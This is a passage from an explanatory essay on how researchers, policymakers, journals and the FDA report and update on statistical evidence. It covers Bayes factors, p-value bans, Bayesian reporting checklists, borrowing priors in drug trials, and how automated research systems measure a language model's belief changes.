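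McDiarmid compared their answers with what Bayes' rule would require. For example, a psychologist might estimate an effect of 0.25 and give an 85% probability that it is above 0.1. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Combining the two estimates as in a meta-analysis gives 0.07. Her probability that the effect is above 0.1 should then fall to 27%, which divides the odds by about 15.

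The psychologists updated substantially in the right direction, but less than this calculation required, whether the replication should have raised or lowered their confidence. Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall. Participants who disliked a replication's result did not become more critical of its methods, and those with a personal stake in a finding did not update less. Some had predicted during the first round how they would respond to various results, and they later updated about as much as predicted.

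The benchmark may be too strict, though. It assumes that the psychologist trusts the replication and that both studies measured the same effect. Suppose she thinks that differences in setting typically change the true effect by 0.1. The replication is then weaker evidence about the original effect, and her probability should fall from 85% to 61% instead of 27%. If she stopped at 61%, McDiarmid's calculation would count her as updating too little. As with the ECMO trials, a modest allowance for heterogeneity greatly changes the answer. McDiarmid accepts that such doubts can justify a smaller update, especially if people raise them before they know the result.

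The benchmark also depends on answers that may be imprecise. If the same psychologist had said 95% instead of 85%, with the same estimate of 0.25, she would have had to drop to 47% to match it.

### Policymakers and confidence intervals

People who act on research have similar difficulties. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which policymakers, practitioners and researchers read results from studies of development programmes. At the start, the policymakers were more optimistic about the programmes than the other two groups, and more certain, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. Participants updated more on good news than on bad, and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. In a later summary, Vivalt (2025) wrote that people update too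 much on results with wide intervals and too little on results with narrow ones.

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study finds an increase of 1 point. If the study's standard error is 1, her estimate should fall to 1.8 points. If the standard error is 4, her estimate should fall only to 4.2. An official who ignores the standard error and moves halfway would estimate 3 points both times, which is too small a change in the first case and too large in the second.

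This weakens the argument that estimates with standard errors are enough. They are enough for a meta-analyst, who will put the standard error into a formula. But an official who reads the paper directly may barely use it, and would probably gain more from a table showing the posterior for each of several priors.

### Reports for readers who disagree

Statistical theory has mostly ignored the differences between readers. The classical model treats an estimate as a decision, as when an analyst helps a firm set a price, and a good estimate is one that leads to a good decision. Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, instead consider an analyst who reports to an audience whose members have different priors or different aims. Each reader sees the report but not the data, and then makes her own decision. The two models judge a report by different losses:

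classical loss = loss from acting on the report as it stands

communication loss = loss after each reader makes the best decision she can, given the report and her own prior

For example, suppose everyone agrees that a treatment can't do harm, but a trial happens to give an estimate one standard error below zero. Changing the estimate to zero certainly brings it closer to the truth, so under the classical model the analyst should change it. But the change leaves readers with less information. The original estimate favours no effect over an effect of one standard error by 4.5 to 1. If readers know that the analyst turns all negative estimates into zeros, they can learn from a printed zero only that the estimate was zero or lower, which favours no effect by 3.2 to 1. The change also biases any later meta-analysis that treats the printed numbers as the original estimates. If the treatment does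 nothing, the average of many such trials will be about 0.4 standard errors above zero.

Researchers usually report the negative estimate. Andrews and Shapiro argue that when the two models imply that different reports are best, their own seems to match scientific practice better.

The same reasoning applies to posteriors. An estimate adjusted towards the author's prior is best for readers who share that prior. As with the ECMO reanalysis, other readers can undo the adjustment if the paper gives its prior and the full posterior distribution, but generally not if it gives only a probability of benefit. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's objection to reporting only a posterior probability, but not his complete ban on posteriors.

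*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026) goes further and treats a posterior distribution as the result to report. It calculates limits on how much readers can lose by treating an approximate posterior as exact. For some types of reader priors and decisions, the approximation can come from the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the data. This could suit authors who don't want to choose a prior, since the bootstrap doesn't require one.

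### Software that searches for surprising results

Some automated research systems record a belief before and after every experiment. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment, and asks again with the results in the prompt. If 6 of 30 answers are yes before the experiment, the system estimates the model's prior probability as (6 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 22%. The system searches for hypotheses that produce the largest change in belief. This change measures how the model reacts to the evidence, which may differ from how strong the evidence is. Searching for the largest change also favours flukes, just as reporting the most striking of 20 subgroups does.

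The original system took each prior from the model without accounting for the system's earlier discoveries. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a finding can then count as surprising even if an earlier experiment already implied it. This is the same mistake as multiplying Bayes factors that were all calculated from the same prior.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether language models update correctly. It fixes the model's prior in advance and uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should believe after each experiment, much as McDiarmid did for psychologists. It also checks whether poor updating leads to worse choices of experiment. A single run isn't enough to show this, because a model that becomes certain after one experiment may be right by luck and outperform an ideal Bayesian.

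## Rules for reporting: a journal's ban, checklists and the FDA's draft guidance

Andrews and Shapiro's model describes what a report should offer readers who disagree, but authors write what journals and regulators will accept. Several editors, methodologists and regulators have written rules to improve reporting. A reader who wants to combine papers can judge such a rule by whether she can recover the likelihood from a paper that follows it.

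### The ban on p-values

Trafimow and Marks (2015), the editors of the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, declared significance testing "invalid" and banned it. *Liberating, or locking away, our best tools?* (Rhodes, 2015) reported that authors could still submit papers with p-values but had to remove the p-values before publication, along with t-values, F-values and any statement that a difference was significant. The editors wanted descriptive statistics instead, such as averages and effect sizes. They encouraged larger samples but set no minimum.

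The journal's editors neither required nor banned Bayesian methods, and said they would judge each case. They objected to priors that give every value equal probability just because nobody knows which values are more likely, which they thought amounted to making up numbers.

The ban also covered confidence intervals, because a 95% interval doesn't establish that the true value is likely to be inside it. That is correct, but it's a poor reason to leave the interval out. Haggstrom (2015) called the decision "moronic". A Bayesian reader can ignore the official interpretation and simply divide the interval's width by 3.92 to get the standard error, as with the ECMO trial. She could also get it by dividing the estimate by its t-value, but the ban removed that too. She then has to work it out from the standard deviations and sizes of the groups:

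standard error of a difference = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Lakens (2016) read some of the first year's articles and complained in a blog post, *So you banned p-values, how's that working out for you?*, that group sizes were missing. Leaving them out does limited harm if the paper gives the total sample size. With 60 people and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the group means is 0.26 if the groups are equal and 0.30 if they have 45 and 15 people.

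Studies that measure the same people twice are more of a problem, because the standard error also depends on the correlation between the two measurements, which the journal's rules don't require papers to report. Suppose 30 people improve by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 on both occasions. The data favour an improvement of 0.3 over none by 2 to 1 if the measurements are uncorrelated, but by 29 to 1 if their correlation is 0.8.

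Lakens could still recalculate a p-value for one article, which based a conclusion about dieting on a correlation. The p-value was 0.026, but the authors had calculated ten correlations, and a standard correction for that would raise it to 0.26. He saw no sign that the ban had led authors to use Bayesian statistics.

*Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* (2019) examined all 31 articles that the journal published in 2016. It found multiple cases in which authors claimed more than their data would have supported if they had considered statistical significance. Readers would mostly have been unable to notice, because the articles lacked the necessary information. Authors also exaggerated long before the ban. The editors might reject significance as a standard for judging the 2016 claims, but a likelihoodist or a Bayesian would need much the same missing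 information to check them.

The ban may have had more influence outside the journal. Etz writes in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* that the American Statistical Association responded by announcing that more than two dozen statisticians were preparing a statement. The statement became the association's 2016 warning about p-values.

### Checklists for Bayesian papers

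Checklists leave the choice of method to authors but call for a full description of it. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites several audits that found reporting in Bayesian papers badly incomplete. Of 17 papers on medical devices, 24% fully reported the prior and 18% reported a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the results change under other priors. Three larger audits covered 34 comparisons of medical treatments, 70 papers in epidemiology and 99 applied papers. The share of papers that reported the prior ranged from 44% to 53% across the three, and the share that reported a sensitivity analysis ranged from 6% to 12%.

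Readers can't recover the likelihood from a posterior unless they know the prior. For example, a posterior with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 could come from an estimate of 2 and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, or from an estimate of 1 and a flat prior. The data are 7.4 times as likely under an effect of 2 as under no effect in the first case, but equally likely under both in the second.

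Kruschke's guidelines have a preamble followed by six steps. In the preamble, authors explain their goals and, if readers need it, why they chose a Bayesian analysis.

| Step | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 1. Model | The variables, the likelihood function, and the prior with its justification |
| 2. Computation | The software, and evidence that its approximations are accurate |
| 3. Posterior | Estimates with credible intervals, a check that the model can reproduce the data, and any Bayes factors, with posterior probabilities for a range of priors |
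| 4. Decisions, if any | The decision rule, its threshold and the estimated effect |
| 5. Sensitivity | How the results and decisions change under other reasonable priors |
| 6. Reproducibility | The data and complete, readable code in a permanent public archive |

For decisions based on a Bayes factor, step 4 also includes reporting the lowest prior probability that would bring the posterior above the threshold. For example, if the Bayes factor is 6 and the authors accept a hypothesis at 95%, only readers who started at 76% or higher should accept it. Readers can then see at once whether the result should convince them, which few would work out from the Bayes factor alone.

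If a paper followed all six steps, a reader could recover the likelihood, and could also change the model and recalculate it. If privacy rules keep the data out of the archive, she would have to work backwards to the likelihood from the prior and the posterior. The guidelines suggest posting artificial data of the same form in such cases, so that others can at least test the code.

The guidelines rely on authors to report all their relevant data and analyses, so they don't protect against selective reporting. A checklist also improves reporting only for the items it lists. In an audit of 11 meta-analyses of single-patient trials, every paper met at least six of the seven criteria on an older checklist, but code was available for only two. All the audits Kruschke cites came before the guidelines, so they can't show whether the guidelines helped. Kruschke also cites a survey about a different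 checklist, whose authors called for research on whether such guidelines work.

A good checklist can help readers even if authors keep using significance tests. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) covers both Bayesian and conventional methods. Its example write-up of a conventional test in a memory study reports a drop in accuracy of 0.15, with a standard error of 0.04. From those two numbers, a reader can calculate that the data favour a drop of 0.15 over one of 0.05 by more than 20 to 1.

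### A proposal to report posterior odds

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, want researchers to report two ratios. One, to be reported with the study's design, is its power (its chance of detecting a real effect) divided by its significance threshold. If a study has 80% power and a 5% threshold, the ratio is 16, so a reader who knows only that the result was significant should multiply her odds that the effect is real by 16. With 25% power, the ratio is only 5.

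Once the results are in, authors should replace this ratio with the Bayes factor, which depends on what they actually found. The two are closely related:

average Bayes factor among significant results, if there is no effect = power / threshold

Individual Bayes factors vary widely around this average. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is an effect, in either direction, of the size that the study has an 80% chance of detecting. A result exactly at p = 0.05 has a Bayes factor of only 2.4, while a result three standard errors from zero has a Bayes factor of 44. Bayarri and colleagues use the formula to argue that even frequentists can accept Bayes factors.

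For authors unwilling to choose a prior, they suggest an upper limit on the Bayes factor that requires only the p-value:

highest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

This gives limits of 2.5 for p = 0.05, 8 for p = 0.01 and 53 for p = 0.001. They would warn readers that a barely significant result is weak evidence, but readers can't multiply them across studies, just as they can't multiply p-values.

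Their "top pick" is for authors to report posterior odds. A large British genetics project did this for 21 associations between genetic variants and diseases. The odds ranged from 10 to 1 against an association to 10⁶⁸ to 1 in favour. A calculation based only on the study's design would have given every association odds of 10 to 1 in favour.

This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's rule that papers should never give posteriors, but a reader who sees the prior odds and the Bayes factor separately can replace the prior odds with her own. Bayarri and colleagues want authors to justify their prior odds, and would also let them report only the Bayes factor. Yudkowsky's worry about evidence the authors haven't seen still applies to the final odds, but a reader can ignore those.

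The Bayes factor itself is the greater obstacle to combining papers. As the precognition experiments showed, Bayes factors from several studies of the same effect can't be combined by multiplying them. Even if a paper followed this proposal in full, readers couldn't recover the likelihood function unless the paper also reported an estimate and a standard error.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for companies that want to base a drug trial's main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis. The recommendations in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) aren't legally binding, but a company that needs the agency's approval has good reason to follow them.

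Most of the examples in the FDA's draft guidance involve borrowing, which means using earlier data to form the prior. For example, the main analysis of a trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, incorporated data from an earlier, smaller trial of the same product. Borrowing is especially attractive for trials in rare diseases and in children, because companies can't recruit many patients.

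In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to fix the prior before the trial and justify it. They should review all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug doesn't work, explain why they excluded any source, and describe what they did to avoid picking favourable studies. They should usually give data borrowed from other studies less than full weight, because adult data given full weight can determine the conclusion whatever a children's trial finds.

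One way to discount earlier data is to raise its likelihood to a power below 1, as Jones and colleagues did with their Bayes factor for economic growth. Suppose trials in adults found a benefit of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and a small trial in children finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.25.

| Power applied to the adult data | Probability of benefit in children, before their trial | After their trial |
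|---|---|---|
| 1 (full borrowing) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 90% |
| 0 (no borrowing) | 50% | 66% |

The same data from children lower the probability in the middle row and raise it in the last row. Other methods borrow less from the adult data when the children's results disagree with them. This gives some protection if the adult data turn out to be irrelevant, but the company has to choose and defend more settings.

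A trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a large enough benefit is high enough:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. Conventional trials usually limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%. With a flat prior, setting a to zero and c to 97.5% gives the same limit, so the ECMO trial's 96% would have been just below the threshold.

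Borrowing breaks this equivalence. If the company applies the 97.5% rule with the prior from the middle row, a drug that does nothing for children passes about 11% of the time. The FDA would accept such a design in some cases. It argues that a company borrows because it has reason to expect an effect, so it makes little sense to judge the design by how it performs when there is none. The alternative is to look at the share of passing drugs that don't work. If the prior is right, that share is at most 2.5%, because each drug that passes has at least a 97.5% chance of working. But if the prior is wrong, the 11% is a real danger, so protection against ineffective drugs depends heavily on how carefully the FDA checks the prior.

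Statisticians disagree about the FDA's draft guidance. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that Andrew Gelman and J. Jack Lee, each writing with co-authors, praised it in *JAMA*. In the same journal, the biostatistician Scott Evans and his co-authors warned that wider use of Bayesian methods could weaken the safeguards that make trial results objective and replicable. By contrast, Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to tying Bayesian decisions to conventional error rates at all. Harrell thinks decision-makers need the probability that the drug works, given the data.

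Companies had more practical concerns. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that two trade groups, PhRMA and BIO, feared the paperwork would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. BIO also wanted to know when the FDA would insist on conventional error rates. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the agency not to treat children as a single group, since doctors can learn more from adult data about teenagers than about small children. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that companies can't always hand over raw data or algorithms.

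congress.wiki's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* counts 53 comments in all. The Federal Register (2026) set a deadline of 13 March for comments that the FDA would consider before starting on the final version. The guidance was still a draft in October, when Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, presented software that writes the justification of a prior for regulators. The software's reports include five measures of conflict between the prior and the data, although Penn acknowledges that all five depend on the same distance between them. Other regulators have done less. Duke-Margolis (2026) notes that China has published guidance on borrowing and that the European Medicines Agency expects to release a paper on Bayesian methods in 2028.

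A submission that follows the draft would give FDA reviewers the model, the prior, the code, and the posterior under priors that borrow different amounts of outside data, so they could recover the likelihood. The draft doesn't require companies to publish any of this. The FDA posts its own reviews of some drugs, including two diabetes drugs for which companies borrowed adult data to support use in children, but a doctor is more likely to read the label. BIO asked how labels should present Bayesian results. If a label gave only a 90% probability that a drug helps children, readers couldn't tell from it that the trial in children had lowered that probability from 94%.

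### Why authors keep reporting as they do

Some of the obstacles are practical. Bayarri and colleagues write that scientists have resisted Bayes factors because they can be hard to calculate and seem subjective. Schubert and colleagues find that researchers are often unsure how to follow even conventional advice with their software. A psychologist may know that she should report a confidence interval with an analysis of variance, a standard test for comparing several groups, but not know how to compute one. Cahusac also complains that commercial packages omit likelihood ratios.

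Full reporting also takes space. Kruschke's worked example only compares the star ratings of two films, but the write-up is long, and some journals have strict word limits. Online supplements largely solve this problem, and Kruschke allows authors to put the details in them. Authors can report a p-value without explaining what it is, but they may have to spend part of the paper explaining Bayesian analysis to reviewers and readers who don't know it.

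Habit also affects whether researchers use reporting guidelines. In the survey Kruschke cites, most editors thought that all authors and reviewers should use them, and authors said they would be more inclined to use them if their peers did. Kruschke adds that many researchers believe they already report everything important, a belief the audits contradict.

Better training and software wouldn't remove the career value of a significant result. In many fields, a p-value below 0.05 is close to a requirement for publication. An author with p = 0.04 can call the result significant. If she follows Bayarri and colleagues instead, she has to tell reviewers that the data favour her hypothesis by at most 2.9 to 1. That makes her paper look weaker than her competitors' unless they do the same. Banning p-values doesn't remove this incentive, because journals and employers can still reward a striking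 claim. The exaggerated conclusions in *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* are what we would expect if they did.

Journals can reduce that pressure by accepting studies before the results are known, as the *Journal of Development Economics* sometimes does. An author whose paper is already accepted has much less to lose by reporting that her data favour the hypothesis by only 2.9 to 1.
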